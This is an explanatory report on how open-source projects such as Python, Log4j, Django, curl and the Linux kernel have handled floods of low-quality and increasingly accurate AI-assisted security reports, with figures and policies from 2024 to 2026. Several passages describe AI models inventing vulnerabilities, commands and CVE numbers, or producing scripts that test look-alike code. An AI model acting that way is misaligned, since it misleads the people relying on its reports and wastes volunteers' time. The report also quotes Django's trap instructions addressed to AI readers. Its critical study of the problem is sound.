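# Low-quality AI security reports: what open-source maintainers beyond curl have said and done

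## What did Seth Larson warn of in December 2024, and what has Python's security team seen since?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Each project has maintainers, many of them volunteers, who are responsible for its code and decide which changes go in. People who find a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, customarily tell the maintainers privately so that they can fix it before attackers learn of it. Since 2024 maintainers have complained that slop reports are clogging this private channel. A slop report is a security report that looks plausible but is wrong or unverified, usually because the sender produced it with an AI model and did not check the result. The best-known complaint comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet. In December 2024 Seth Larson, who works on the security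 of the Python programming language, described the same problem in a blog post, *New era of slop security reports for open source*, and proposed what reporters, platforms and maintainers should do about it.

### How a private report reaches Python

The Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, publishes a fairly typical procedure for handling security reports. It covers CPython, the main implementation of Python, and pip, the program that installs Python packages. Reporters contact the Python Security Response Team (PSRT) by email or through GitHub Security Advisories, a ticket system on the code-hosting site GitHub where they can talk to the team privately. Under the rules in the foundation's *Python Security Response Team (PSRT)*, an administrator reads emailed reports first, rejects some and asks the senders of the rest to file again on GitHub. A team member then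 volunteers to coordinate each report. If nobody volunteers within three days, a bot picks someone.

The coordinator first triages the report, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. An ordinary bug can go to the public issue tracker, where anyone may work on it. For a vulnerability, the team reserves a number in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, scores the severity and ensures that someone develops a fix in a private copy of the code. The reporter and the team may discuss the flaw openly only after the project has announced it in an advisory, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Python Security* page. The whole process has a limit of 90 days.

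A security team has to read every report, because no one can tell a true report from a false one until someone who knows the code has looked at it. If a true report goes unread, users keep running software with a vulnerability that at least one stranger knows about. PSRT members may bring in other Python developers to judge a particular report, but they must not share unpublished information about a vulnerability, even with colleagues at their own workplace. In 2024 the members were mostly volunteer core developers, who also maintain the language, according to the slides for PyCon US's *State of Python Supply Chain Security* (2024).

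### The post and its diagnosis

Larson is an exception because the foundation pays him. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, sponsors his post as Security Developer-in-Residence. In *Introduction from Security Developer-in-Residence*, he told Python's developers that he came to the job from maintaining packages, chiefly urllib3 and Requests, which Python programs use to fetch data over the web. When he wrote about slop, he was on the triage teams of CPython, pip, urllib3, Requests and a handful of other projects.

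Many such projects reach their users through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which pip downloads packages. The post is about reports on the projects' own code. Another engineer, Mike Fiedler, handles flaws in PyPI itself and malicious packages uploaded to it. In Talk Python's *Security of everything at PyCon 2026*, Larson described his own job as more or less everything except PyPI's back end.

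Larson had noticed an uptick in reports that were "extremely low-quality, spammy, and LLM-hallucinated", according to his post as quoted in Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "hallucinated" means made up but presented as fact.) Bad reports were not new. Stenberg had counted 415 vulnerability reports over curl's history, including years before chatbots were available, and found about two-thirds of them worthless. But bad reports now looked legitimate at first glance, so someone had to spend time refuting them. Stenberg said that the better they looked, the longer this took.

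ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* reproduced a passage in which Larson wrote that the trouble is spread over thousands of projects, and that the sensitivity of security reports discourages maintainers from sharing their experiences or asking for help. A maintainer who gets three bogus reports in a month can't easily tell whether that is bad luck or a trend. Larson sat on several teams at once and could compare. In a sentence quoted by TechSpot, he said he suspected that if it was happening to the few projects he could see, it was happening on a large scale. That was a reasonable guess, but his sample was small and unrepresentative, since well-known Python projects presumably attract more people hoping to find vulnerabilities than an obscure library does. He also thought the reports caused confusion, stress and frustration, as well as lost hours,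 for people who had volunteered their time.

Larson (2024) listed language models, spurious results from scanning tools, and reporters' lack of critical thinking as possible causes when he announced *Slop security reports for open source* to his newsletter's readers on 3 December. His example from urllib3 fits the last two better than it fits AI. Someone sent the project a report because a tool flagged its use of SSLv2 as insecure. A library that still accepted SSLv2, a 1990s encryption protocol that was broken long ago, would deserve a report, but urllib3 mentioned it only to disable it. A program has to name SSLv2 to refuse it, so a tool that searches for the name will flag the line that provides the protection.

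An old-fashioned pattern-matching scanner can make a mistake like that without any AI model. The problem was that someone forwarded the tool's output without finding out what the line did. To answer, a maintainer has to open the code, check that the protocol is off everywhere, and write back, which takes far longer than forwarding a warning.

### What he asked of reporters, platforms and maintainers

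Larson told reporters not to use AI systems to detect vulnerabilities at all. He argued that such systems cannot understand code, and that finding a vulnerability requires "human-level concepts like intent, common usage, and context". The SSLv2 report illustrates this, because assessing it depended on knowing what the line was for. He also wanted a person to review each report before it was submitted, and asked reporters not to spam projects and to "show up with patches, not just reports". Writing a patch, or proposed correction to the code, saves the maintainer work and can also show the reporter that the report is wrong. Anyone who tried to correct urllib3's supposed use of SSLv2 would have discovered that the only code to delete was the safeguard.

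The flat ban on using AI to find vulnerabilities has not held up well. At PyCon US in May 2026, Larson hosted a discussion among a handful of open-source maintainers. According to the Python Software Foundation's *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026* (2026), reports from people using language models had brought many duplicates and much poor work, but also more valid or nearly valid findings. Human review and patches are still worth asking for, however good the models become. Larson had also complained in February 2026, in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, about reports as long as a blog post, which take longer to judge, whether or not they are true.

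From the platforms through which reports travel he wanted several things:

- Systems to stop automated or abusive reporting, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep out bots.
- A way to make a report public without publishing a vulnerability record.
- Removal of the public credit that abusive reporters receive, and with it the reward for abuse.
- Limits on how far newly registered users can file security reports.

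The second item would let maintainers publish a report without also publishing a vulnerability record. If the two are tied together, a maintainer who wants to show others a bogus report has to announce a vulnerability that does not exist. Separating them would let maintainers compare notes, which they cannot do now according to the diagnosis, and name offenders. Limits on new accounts are less precise. They affect both a spammer who opens a fresh account and a student reporting a genuine flaw for the first time, and Larson acknowledged that many reporters act in good faith and do high-quality work.

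Finally, Larson advised maintainers to treat low-quality reports as if they were malicious, whatever the sender's intent. He said they should put as much effort into replying as the reporter put into the report, which he put at "near zero". His suggested response is to say that the report looks AI-generated, incorrect or like spam, add "Please respond with more justification for this report", and close it.

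### Can a maintainer afford near-zero effort?

This is the riskiest advice in the post, because dismissing a true report can do more harm than spending some hours on a false one. The flaw stays in place, which leaves many people exposed when the software is as widely used as CPython or Requests. The reporter may also lose patience and publish the flaw.

Larson's wording removes much of the danger because it asks the person making the claim to prove it. Someone who has found a real flaw can reply with a proof of concept, a short script that demonstrates it, so the brusque first answer causes only a short delay. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's output generally has less to offer, though the test can fail. Stenberg suspected one sender of using a language model to write the follow-up messages as well as the report. The wording works worst on an honest reporter with poor English who let a model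 tidy up the prose, takes the accusation as an insult and goes away. In such a case, the maintainer's suspicion rests on style, which is weak evidence of whether the reported flaw is real.

Python's own team is gentler. The rejection template in the PSRT's guide is for use after a coordinator has decided that the report does not describe a vulnerability. In it, the team accuses the reporter of nothing and invites them to reply if they disagree.

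Other projects seem to have gone further than Larson proposed. In May 2026, a participant in a mailing-list discussion hosted by Openwall (2026) warned that many projects now send AI-generated submissions "straight to the bit bucket", meaning they discard them, and that reporters should not expect a reply. This is one person's impression, not backed by figures. Where it is accurate, the safeguard in Larson's advice is lost, because a reporter who gets no answer does not know that anyone wanted more justification.

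Even this may matter less than it used to. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who works on the Go programming language, points out that many of the bugs now being reported are "shallow" to language models, meaning easy for them to find. A project can therefore ban a sender of slop and wait for somebody with a better-run model to report the same vulnerability properly. He says nobody could have banned researchers so freely a year earlier. The reasoning is sound for shallow flaws, although an attacker with the same model can also find them during the wait. It doesn't help with a deep flaw that only one person has found and described badly. The near-zero answer is therefore defensible as a first reply, provided that the maintainer sends it and somebody reads what comes back.

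### Shame, trust and money

A month after the post, Larson doubted that his own technical proposals would help much. "I don't think there are very many feasible, scalable technological solutions to this," he said in IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025). He preferred what he called the social lever, shaming people who abuse volunteers' time until the practice became unacceptable. He conceded that this makes people uncomfortable but said he did not know what else to do.

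Shame works only if senders care what maintainers think, and his account of their motives gives some reason to hope they do. He said reporters want credit for finding a bug, and AI lets them seek it with the least possible work. He guessed that curl's reporters also wanted money, since curl ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. But Python pays nothing, "and yet we still get some". The PSRT's guide similarly notes that reporters who learn their finding is only an ordinary bug often don't file it publicly, because it won't get a CVE number. Someone who wants a line on a CV might well mind public embarrassment, though someone running an automated tool under a throwaway account would not.

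By 2026 Larson was putting more emphasis on people. In July he asked Talk Python's listeners to support the projects they depend on with engineering time (a place on a security team, for instance) or money, because "security is not free". In the slides for a EuroPython talk that month, *Learning from the not-so-secret Python security cabal* (Larson, 2026), he discussed trust. He asked whether secrecy was hampering triage, fixing or the team's mental well-being, and suggested that accepting help is less risky when a report is of low severity or came from a language model. His reasoning is presumably the same as Valsorda's, that a flaw any model can find is not much of a secret. He had complained in 2024 that secrecy isolates maintainers, and these reports could be handled with less of it.

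Anyone can now join the PSRT if an existing member nominates them and two-thirds of the votes are in favour, subject to a veto by Python's governing council. Members who have been inactive for six months face removal, which discourages people from joining just to read about unpublished flaws. The Python Software Foundation's *Security policy* also now puts team members' well-being and safety ahead of the technical merit of any report.

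### The numbers since 2024

In mid-2026, Hugo van Kemenade, a Python release manager and PSRT member, published the series of figures for Python that Larson's warning had lacked. In *Security* (2026), he counted the private reports that had arrived through GitHub Security Advisories since July 2024. The monthly averages below are calculated from his totals.

| Period | Reports through GitHub | Average per month |
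|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 18 | 3 |
| 2025 | 41 | about 3.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 175 | about 29 |

The monthly rate recorded in 2026 was more than eight times that of 2025, which overstates the growth. The team had only fairly recently begun to encourage reporters to use GitHub instead of email, so some of the 175 reports would previously have been emailed.

Email discussions rose from about 15 a month between 2023 and 2025 to as many as 50 in 2026, whereas they should have dropped if reporters had simply changed channels. The email and GitHub counts can overlap, because the team asks people who write by email to file again on GitHub. Email had also reached about 40 discussions a month in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots were in common use, so high email volume is not by itself a sign of AI.

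In November 2026 the foundation estimated that the volume of reports and CVEs for Python and pip was three to four times that of a year earlier. This estimate is lower than the GitHub totals and probably more accurate.

That estimate includes CVEs, which the PSRT assigns only after accepting that a vulnerability is real, so a slop report takes time but should not end in one. Python's CVEs stayed below 20 every year from 2007 to 2024 and came to just over 20 in 2025. A chart by Larson that van Kemenade cites projected around 65 for 2026. (Advisories for CPython and pip, a slightly different count, came to 16 in 2025, already a record according to the Python Software Foundation's *Join the Python Security Response Team* (2026).) If confirmed vulnerabilities are growing at about the same pace as reports, low-quality reports cannot explain the whole increase, and the team has more real flaws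 to fix as well as more false ones to refute.

Van Kemenade writes that the team closes many reports as ordinary bugs and many others as neither security problems nor bugs, but he does not give the share of each, and his totals do not separate reports made with AI from the others. The evidence of the burden on individuals is only anecdotal. Attendees at the PyCon discussion heard that handling vulnerabilities used to take about a fifth of the time people spent on a project and now took "almost all" of it. The foundation called that figure frightening, since many contributors had not volunteered to do security work.

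On 3 November 2026, the Python Software Foundation announced in *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026) that it had hired Brett Smith, a developer and Linux administrator with a background in non-profits, to work alongside Larson and Fiedler. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is paying for the position. Smith's duties include fixing vulnerabilities, helping to run the foundation's CVE numbering and removing malware from PyPI. The foundation also expects the hire to free up time to streamline the PSRT's procedures so that it can handle the new volume of reports.

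## Which other projects and foundations have complained, and has the problem changed?

In 2024, Larson could only guess that other projects were receiving the same kind of reports. Maintainers of several of them have since published accounts, and their complaints differ. Some received reports of flaws that did not exist. Others received reports that accurately described how their software behaves but presented it as an attack, or that described plausible variations on flaws they had already fixed. In 2026, several maintainers said that most of the reports they received were now accurate, but that handling them had still become more work.

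### Findings with nothing behind them

The crudest reports describe things that do not exist. In mid-2025 a developer of systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, wrote that its bug bounty had received at least four such reports in two weeks. Their steps for reproducing the flaws used commands that systemd does not have, and the CVE numbers they cited were placeholders or did not exist. The developer was replying to brauner, a Linux kernel developer who had seen people report normal system behaviour to the kernel's security team as vulnerabilities.

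Apache Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write logs, received many more worthless reports. Its volunteers have good reason to read the reports they get, because attackers exploited a Log4j flaw across the internet in 2021. One of the volunteers, Piotr Karwasz, published the project's figures in early 2026 in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, under his GitHub name, ppkarwasz. In the 17 months to November 2025, the project's bug bounty received 32 reports, about two a month, and three of them led to published vulnerabilities. Then 17 arrived in December, 20 in January and 13 in February. Over those three months, people filed only about 20 ordinary bug reports.

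Karwasz estimated that perhaps one in twenty security reports described even a minor, legitimate issue. Only about 9% of earlier reports had led to a published vulnerability. Publication is a stricter test than describing a minor, legitimate issue, so quality fell further than a drop from 9% to 5% suggests.

He announced that he would spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on such reports. He proposed that maintainers quickly sort reports into serious and questionable ones, and that the questionable ones may wait weeks or months. This is safer than discarding them, because somebody reads them eventually. But a quick look may not be enough to recognise a serious report, so a badly described report of a real flaw could wait for months.

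Log4j has not published the hours it spent, but a hypothetical figure from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, allows a rough illustration. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* of March 2026, he spoke of the burden "if it takes a maintainer two to eight hours" to deal with a report. At that rate, Log4j's 50 reports would take 100 to 400 hours. With one legitimate issue in every twenty reports, the project would spend roughly 40 to 160 hours for each. A volunteer who gave Log4j ten hours a week and kept to the 20% cap would have 26 hours for security reports in three months, enough for three to 13 of the 50. Someone who dismissed obvious nonsense in minutes would need far less time, but Karwasz wrote that the team had been trying to give thoughtful answers even to very poor reports.

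### Attackers who are already inside

Many worthless reports contain no invented facts. A developer who goes by defnull describes four such reports in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. In each of them the attack works only if something else has already gone wrong:

- A web application serves files from a public folder. If the folder contains a link to the server's list of user accounts, a visitor may be able to download the list.
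- A web framework lets developers add headers, the lines of technical information that precede a web page. If a developer puts a stranger's input there unchecked, and the server software also ignores the standard for headers, an attacker can insert headers of their own.
- A function raises an error on malformed text, which the sender said an attacker could use to knock the service out. The proof of concept called this internal function directly and so skipped the checks that normally surround it.
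- A web application unpacks signed cookies with a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. If the secret signing key leaks, an attacker can forge a cookie and run commands on the server.

The senders ignored the threat model, a project's statement of which attackers and situations it defends against. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other software for running applications across many machines, gave a simple example in April 2026: if only someone with full administrator rights can use a program, its ability to do what administrators do is not a vulnerability. According to defnull, these reports come most often from people who tell a model to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones, and the model returns a finding anyway.

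The cookie report is harder to dismiss than the others. The leak of the key is a separate failure, but the choice of tool makes it much worse, because an attacker who could otherwise only forge cookies can take over the server. defnull makes an exception for bugs that drastically increase the impact of another common bug, and says maintainers should fix them, though usually as public issues without a CVE. A maintainer has to spend time judging whether the cookie report qualifies.

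A proof of concept does not always show that a report is valid, either. Contributors to the CNCF's post had received some that did not compile. Others attacked model-written code that resembled the project's own. These scripts run and appear to succeed, but they demonstrate nothing about the real program. Larson's advice to ask for more justification is therefore less effective at filtering reports than it looks, since someone must still read the script closely enough to notice what it attacks.

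### Variations on old flaws

In *Recent trends in the work of the Django Security Team* (2026), the security team of Django, a framework for building websites in Python, complained that almost every report was now a variation on an earlier vulnerability. The team published this in February, the day after Django released fixes for six vulnerabilities. In 2024, Django had published a flaw that let outsiders work out which user names exist on a site, and one of the six fixes closed a similar hole in the login code for one particular web server. Two others concerned the names that programs give to database columns, which an attacker might use to insert database commands. A flaw published in 2022 had started a stream of reports about such names, and those reports had already led to four security releases in a row in late 2025.

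A language model makes such variations easy to produce. Someone can give it a published advisory and ask where else in the code the same pattern occurs. The results are often technically plausible, but the team says they are only sometimes worth fixing. The team now spends less effort on discovery and more on deciding how far a precedent extends. Once it has accepted one obscure case as a vulnerability, it has trouble refusing a slightly more obscure one, and every acceptance sets a new precedent.

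The Django team listed several options, including one developer's earlier proposal to redesign the code that handles column names, which would address all reports of that kind at once. The team could also expect Django's users to do more to check their own input, give less weight to its past decisions, or fix minor flaws in public. It feared that it would underreact, and that reporters would contest its refusals and take up its time anyway. For the moment, it chose to stay consistent with its past decisions, even if that sometimes means issuing six patches.

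Django also received duplicates nearly every day, either of reports it was still handling or of vulnerabilities it had already fixed and announced. Only the second kind shows carelessness, because reporters can check published advisories but not the private queue of pending reports.

### The load beyond single projects

Robinson, of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and less popular ones about one a month, but some projects now get hundreds at a time. Axios found that low-quality reports were still concentrated on the most popular projects. James Ranson, who maintains the smaller project Trickster, said he and others were praying not to be next. They have some reason to worry, because autonomous agents such as OpenClaw now let almost anyone search projects for bugs and file the results without reading them. Robinson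 also said many senders lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's questions.

In *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up*, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js and other JavaScript projects, described how the burden spreads to users. Node.js itself received more than 30 reports in a month, compared with the usual six or seven. When someone reports a vulnerability in a widely used package, automated tools can raise alarms throughout large companies, whose staff may then feel forced to upgrade hastily even if the risk is low. The foundation had an interest in stressing the burden because the same post asked those companies for money, but Django's team also listed the interruption to its users among the drawbacks of a security release.

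In its April post, the CNCF wrote that evaluating one low-quality report can take hours to days. It also wrote that people without expertise could now easily find real vulnerabilities and just as easily write convincing reports of false ones. This mixture makes triage harder than it would be if every report were junk. Kubernetes, which has more elaborate procedures than most projects, had many reports in triage and was beginning to get stuck at the next stage, developing and releasing fixes.

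### Better reports in 2026

The change is easiest to follow in the Linux kernel, which has a private mailing list for security reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, said in *Quote of the week* (2025) that the security team was getting about one AI-hallucinated report a week. Willy Tarreau, who also handles reports on the list, covered a longer period in a comment reposted by Simon Willison (2026). He said the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then around ten a week over the past year, with low-quality AI reports accounting for the increase. Since January 2026 it had received five to ten a day. He said most of these latest reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

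In late March 2026, hanno (2026), a security specialist who admitted to a bias towards stories of AI failing, wrote that they were running out of reasons to doubt that AI tools had become very good at finding vulnerabilities. Kroah-Hartman replied, "It is real," and pointed to an interview he had given The Register on the subject. A systemd developer added that the quality of reports to that project had "skyrocketed" in late 2025, only months after the four invented reports.

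The maintainers of FFmpeg, which encodes and decodes video in most browsers and streaming services, also changed their tone, but for a different reason. In August 2025, Niedermayer (2025) told fellow developers in *fuzzer and security issues* that a continuous stream of security issues was one reason a release was late. Most of the issues came from automated testing, but some reports were now generated entirely by Big Sleep, Google's AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. That autumn, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the maintainers called one of Big Sleep's findings "CVE slop". The finding was a real bug in code for playing the video of a 1995 computer game, and they fixed it. They objected that a trillion-dollar company was searching volunteers' code and leaving the volunteers to write the patches on a 90-day deadline.

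In April 2026, FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending "real patches" for a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Asked why it was not angry about AI slop this time, the project replied that the patches appeared to be written by humans. Google's earlier report was also accurate, but Anthropic supplied fixes as well as finding the flaw, so FFmpeg's friendlier response is poor evidence that AI findings became more accurate.

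Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, while the volume of reports had doubled. Better models may not be the only cause, because curl had stopped paying for reports in February. Stenberg also ran what he called an unscientific poll on social media, and people from more than 25 other projects, including Django and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend.

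### What maintainers mean by "accurate"

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, took a more negative view than Kroah-Hartman. In May 2026 he called the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because several people were running the same tools on the same code and reporting the same bugs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. He also pointed to new kernel documentation that describes most bugs reported through the security team as "just regular bugs" that their senders had wrongly classed as security problems, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026).

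This is consistent with Tarreau's statement that most reports are correct, if "correct" means that the bug exists. The systemd developer drew the same distinction, saying that AI models often report real bugs that are not security issues because they misinterpret a complicated security model. hanno answered that people have the same difficulty, and that the line between a bug and a security issue is partly a value judgement.

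The success rate for a batch of findings from November 2026 depends heavily on whether ordinary bugs count. Curl's maintainers had enrolled the project in a scanning service run by Anthropic, which sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one proposed a patch that would have created the flaw it warned of. So 91% of the findings identified a real problem and 11% a vulnerability. Curl had meanwhile raised its threshold for a minor vulnerability, which makes the 11% hard to compare with the figure from April.

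Other disagreements may come down to timing. Karwasz's figures stop in February 2026, before the improvement at curl, so they don't show whether Log4j's reports got better later. The CNCF was still describing a sharp rise in low-quality reports in April, while the maintainers at PyCon in May described the reports as mixed. Kroah-Hartman's figure of one hallucinated report a week in 2025 is hard to reconcile with Tarreau's recollection, which implies about seven a week, unless they had different months in mind.

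Nearly all these figures are estimates by the people doing the work, who define a good report differently and have no outsider checking their judgements. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) provides independent measurements of a related problem. It covers more than two million pull requests (proposed code changes) and public issues in 294 widely used projects, and compares what happened in 2025 with a statistical model's estimate of the year without the spread of AI tools. Projects received more pull requests than estimated and accepted a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was about 18% below the estimate.

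That supports the general impression that outside contributions got worse. But pull requests are not private vulnerability reports, and what looks like an effect of AI in this comparison could come from other changes in 2025. The comparison also provides no evidence about whether security reports improved in 2026.

### Why a true report can cost more than a false one

Maintainers can close a false report once they have refuted it, but a true one requires further work. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that he verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code, writes an advisory, and discusses all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. In May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, and halfway through a release cycle it had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

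Some reporters now include a patch. In the November batch, a few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

Each fix that comes out of these hours makes curl safer. But Karwasz can let questionable reports wait because about nineteen in twenty are worthless. A team that expects most of its reports to be right takes a much larger risk by waiting, even if the typical flaw is minor. When Stenberg wrote in May, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. In October 2026 it was due to release fixes for one and for 21 lesser flaws.

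The strain also falls differently on volunteers. On 31 July 2026, Russ Allbery (2026) argued in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, on the oss-security mailing list, that many people maintain software because they enjoy it but handle urgent security reports mostly from a sense of obligation. He said they can ignore junk with a clear conscience, but feel very bad when they have no time for "quite possibly legitimate" reports, which he called "a reliable source of burnout". He doubted that money would solve this for small projects, because many of their maintainers already have jobs and no spare time, and few would be offered enough money for long enough to quit those jobs. He expected large projects with corporate funding to be fine.

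Allbery argued from experience and offered no figures. Stenberg's case suggests that Allbery was too hopeful about paid maintainers. Stenberg works on curl full time, and in May he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

Curl's maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that within days they felt relief and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. Several other projects followed their example. Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had gained anything from the break, though he thought it unlikely. He also belongs to security teams that worked through July, and their flood of reports had not really slowed.

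## What should reporters have to do before they send a report?

Curl's maintainers got a break in July by refusing all reports, including good ones. A project that keeps accepting reports can instead make senders do more of the work beforehand, which reverses an old courtesy. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda recalls telling new members of Go's security team that they could treat most feedback as a gift and ignore it if they liked, but not vulnerability reports. Researchers who reported a flaw confidentially instead of publishing it were doing the project a favour, so the project owed them something in return.

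Projects now set conditions for sending a report. Some have written rules about the use of AI. Others limit the length and form of a report, whether a person or AI wrote it.

### Rules about AI

Django's security team had rules about AI by July 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted them on his blog. Reporters who use AI must say which tools they used and what they used them for, such as analysing the code or writing the exploit. They must also verify that the vulnerability is real and reproducible, and must not send invented code or refer to features that Django does not have. The team closes reports that look like unverified AI output without replying, and may ban people who keep sending poor reports.

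Verifying a finding before reporting it catches the false claims that make slop reports a problem. Disclosing AI use doesn't separate true reports from false ones, since the same model can produce both, but it can help with triage. If a model found the flaw, the team can expect duplicate reports and has less reason to keep the flaw secret.

Django's rule is hard to enforce because the team can't see whether a reporter verified anything, so it has to decide whether to close a report based on how the report looks. The rule also doesn't invite reporters to justify their claims, unlike the reply Larson suggested in 2024.

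Django's current policy also addresses AI models directly, presumably because people paste the policy into a chatbot or let an agent read it. It tells the model to name itself and to point out anything in its output that might break the rules. The model should then end the report with a short paragraph on the meaning of life according to Monty Python and on its view of P = NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The team doesn't explain this request, but it looks like a trap for people who don't read their reports before sending them, since anyone who did would delete the paragraph. It works only if the model has read the policy and follows it.

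### Rules about length and form

In *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, Larson proposes that projects limit a first report to six sentences and, optionally, a short proof of concept. The reporter may not say whether the behaviour is a vulnerability or state its severity, either as a word such as "critical" or as a CVSS score, the usual numerical rating. The maintainers decide both, and the reporter can write more once they have accepted the report. If a report breaks the rules, the maintainers send a standard reply that links to the policy and asks for a shorter version. Larson suggests letting minor breaches pass when the sender seems to be acting in good faith.

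Larson deliberately left AI out of the sentence limit so that "there's no ambiguity about whether a given report follows the policy". A maintainer can count sentences in seconds without guessing who wrote them, and the sender has little to dispute. The limit also applies to conscientious researchers who write at length. Larson acknowledges that many of them put everything into the first message to avoid a long exchange or resistance from the project.

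The length limit makes false reports quicker to read, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending them, because a chatbot can describe an imaginary flaw as easily in six sentences as in a longer report. Only the proof of concept helps show whether the claim is true, and Larson made it optional.

Django now uses both approaches. In the "Respecting maintainer time" section of its current policy, the team asks for a brief description, the versions tested and a working proof of concept. It rules out severity scores, long background sections and verdicts because "extensive upfront analysis makes triage slower, not faster". Reporters with several findings must wait for the result of the first before sending the next, unless the findings are closely related. That way, if a reporter has misunderstood what Django defends against, the team can explain it once rather than in reply to every report.

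### Python's mixture

The Python Software Foundation also combines the two approaches in its policy for CPython. It asks for a few sentences in plain text, without a severity score. Ideally, the reporter adds a script whose exit code shows whether the vulnerability is present, so that a developer can rerun it after writing a fix. Only one requirement mentions AI. Anyone who uses a language model to search for vulnerabilities, or who reports a large batch, must first check the facts, for instance that the functions named in the report exist, but the foundation doesn't ask which model they used.

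Reporters may therefore use AI to search for vulnerabilities, which Larson advised against in 2024, but the foundation holds whoever submits a report responsible for its contents.

Before submitting, reporters must also compare their finding with Python's threat models and, where possible, cite the relevant one. The policy lists several exclusions. For example, pickle, a Python tool for storing data, can run code hidden in the data it loads, but this does not count as a vulnerability because Python's documentation describes it.

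Reporters can meet the requirement and still follow Larson's wish that they give no verdict, although the two seem to conflict. A reporter can drop any finding that the threat model excludes and leave the decision to the team in every other case.

A written threat model can also affect how an AI tool classifies its findings. In *not a security issue*, Nesbitt (2026) describes an AI scan of curl that found a flaw an attacker could trigger only if the user ran curl with settings the attacker had supplied. The model's output cited curl's policy, which excludes such cases, and classified the finding as an ordinary quality problem, so nobody had to triage it as a security report. Nesbitt saw less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy, though this is one person's observation.

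Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that documenting a threat model doesn't guarantee better reports, but gives maintainers something to point to when they decline a report.

Python may reject future reports from people who repeatedly fail to respect its policy, or ban them from its GitHub organisation, "regardless of technical merit". The team could therefore turn away a correct report because of its sender's record, which matters most when nobody else is likely to find the flaw. A beginner who gets the format wrong once is at least protected, because the sanctions apply only to repeated failures.

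### Evidence from public bug trackers

*Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) provides data for a partial test of these rules. It covers 120,918 bug reports that people filed in 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The projects were the Linux kernel and 100 others drawn at random from a pool of popular GitHub repositories. An AI model labelled the reports, a second model repeated the work, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements.

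Liu and colleagues identified AI involvement in 3,000 reports. In 2,508 of them, a person ran into the bug and AI helped with the diagnosis or the report. In 396, AI found the bug. In the remaining 96, maintainers suspected AI involvement without confirmation.

The reports involving AI were more complete. About 51% contained everything needed for an investigation, compared with 34% of the others, and a gap of nearly nine percentage points remained when Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter. But the AI-involved reports were not significantly more likely to be valid. Maintainers confirmed 61% of the AI-involved reports on which they reached a verdict and 51% of the others, but this difference disappeared in the same-project comparison. A polished, thorough report is therefore weak evidence of a real bug.

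The reports involving AI were also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters compared with 1,636 for the others, which fits Larson's complaint. His limit could do harm if reporters left out information that maintainers need. Across all the reports, those that omitted the affected component, the conditions that trigger the bug or the steps to reproduce it were less likely to be valid. A reporter can usually fit all three into six sentences and a script.

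Reports were more likely to be valid when AI had helped to reproduce or test the bug. The odds ratio for validity was 2.25, after adjustment for the project, the quarter and several features of the report. If a comparable report had a 50% chance of being valid, that ratio would correspond to a chance of about 69%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 4.38. When AI had helped with writing, the ratio was 1.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

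Testing may not be what made those reports valid, since a real bug is easier to reproduce than an imaginary one. But a project can still use successful reproduction to separate true reports from false ones. Knowing whether a chatbot wrote the prose doesn't help with that, so a project that rejects reports for sounding like AI is filtering on the wrong feature.

The script itself can be wrong. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of explicitly AI-generated reproducers (code or steps meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of the others. The first figure represents only eight of 34 reproducers, so the exact rate could be quite different in a larger sample, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Liu and colleagues advise reporters to run generated tests on the affected version, send the actual output, and label unconfirmed claims as hypotheses.

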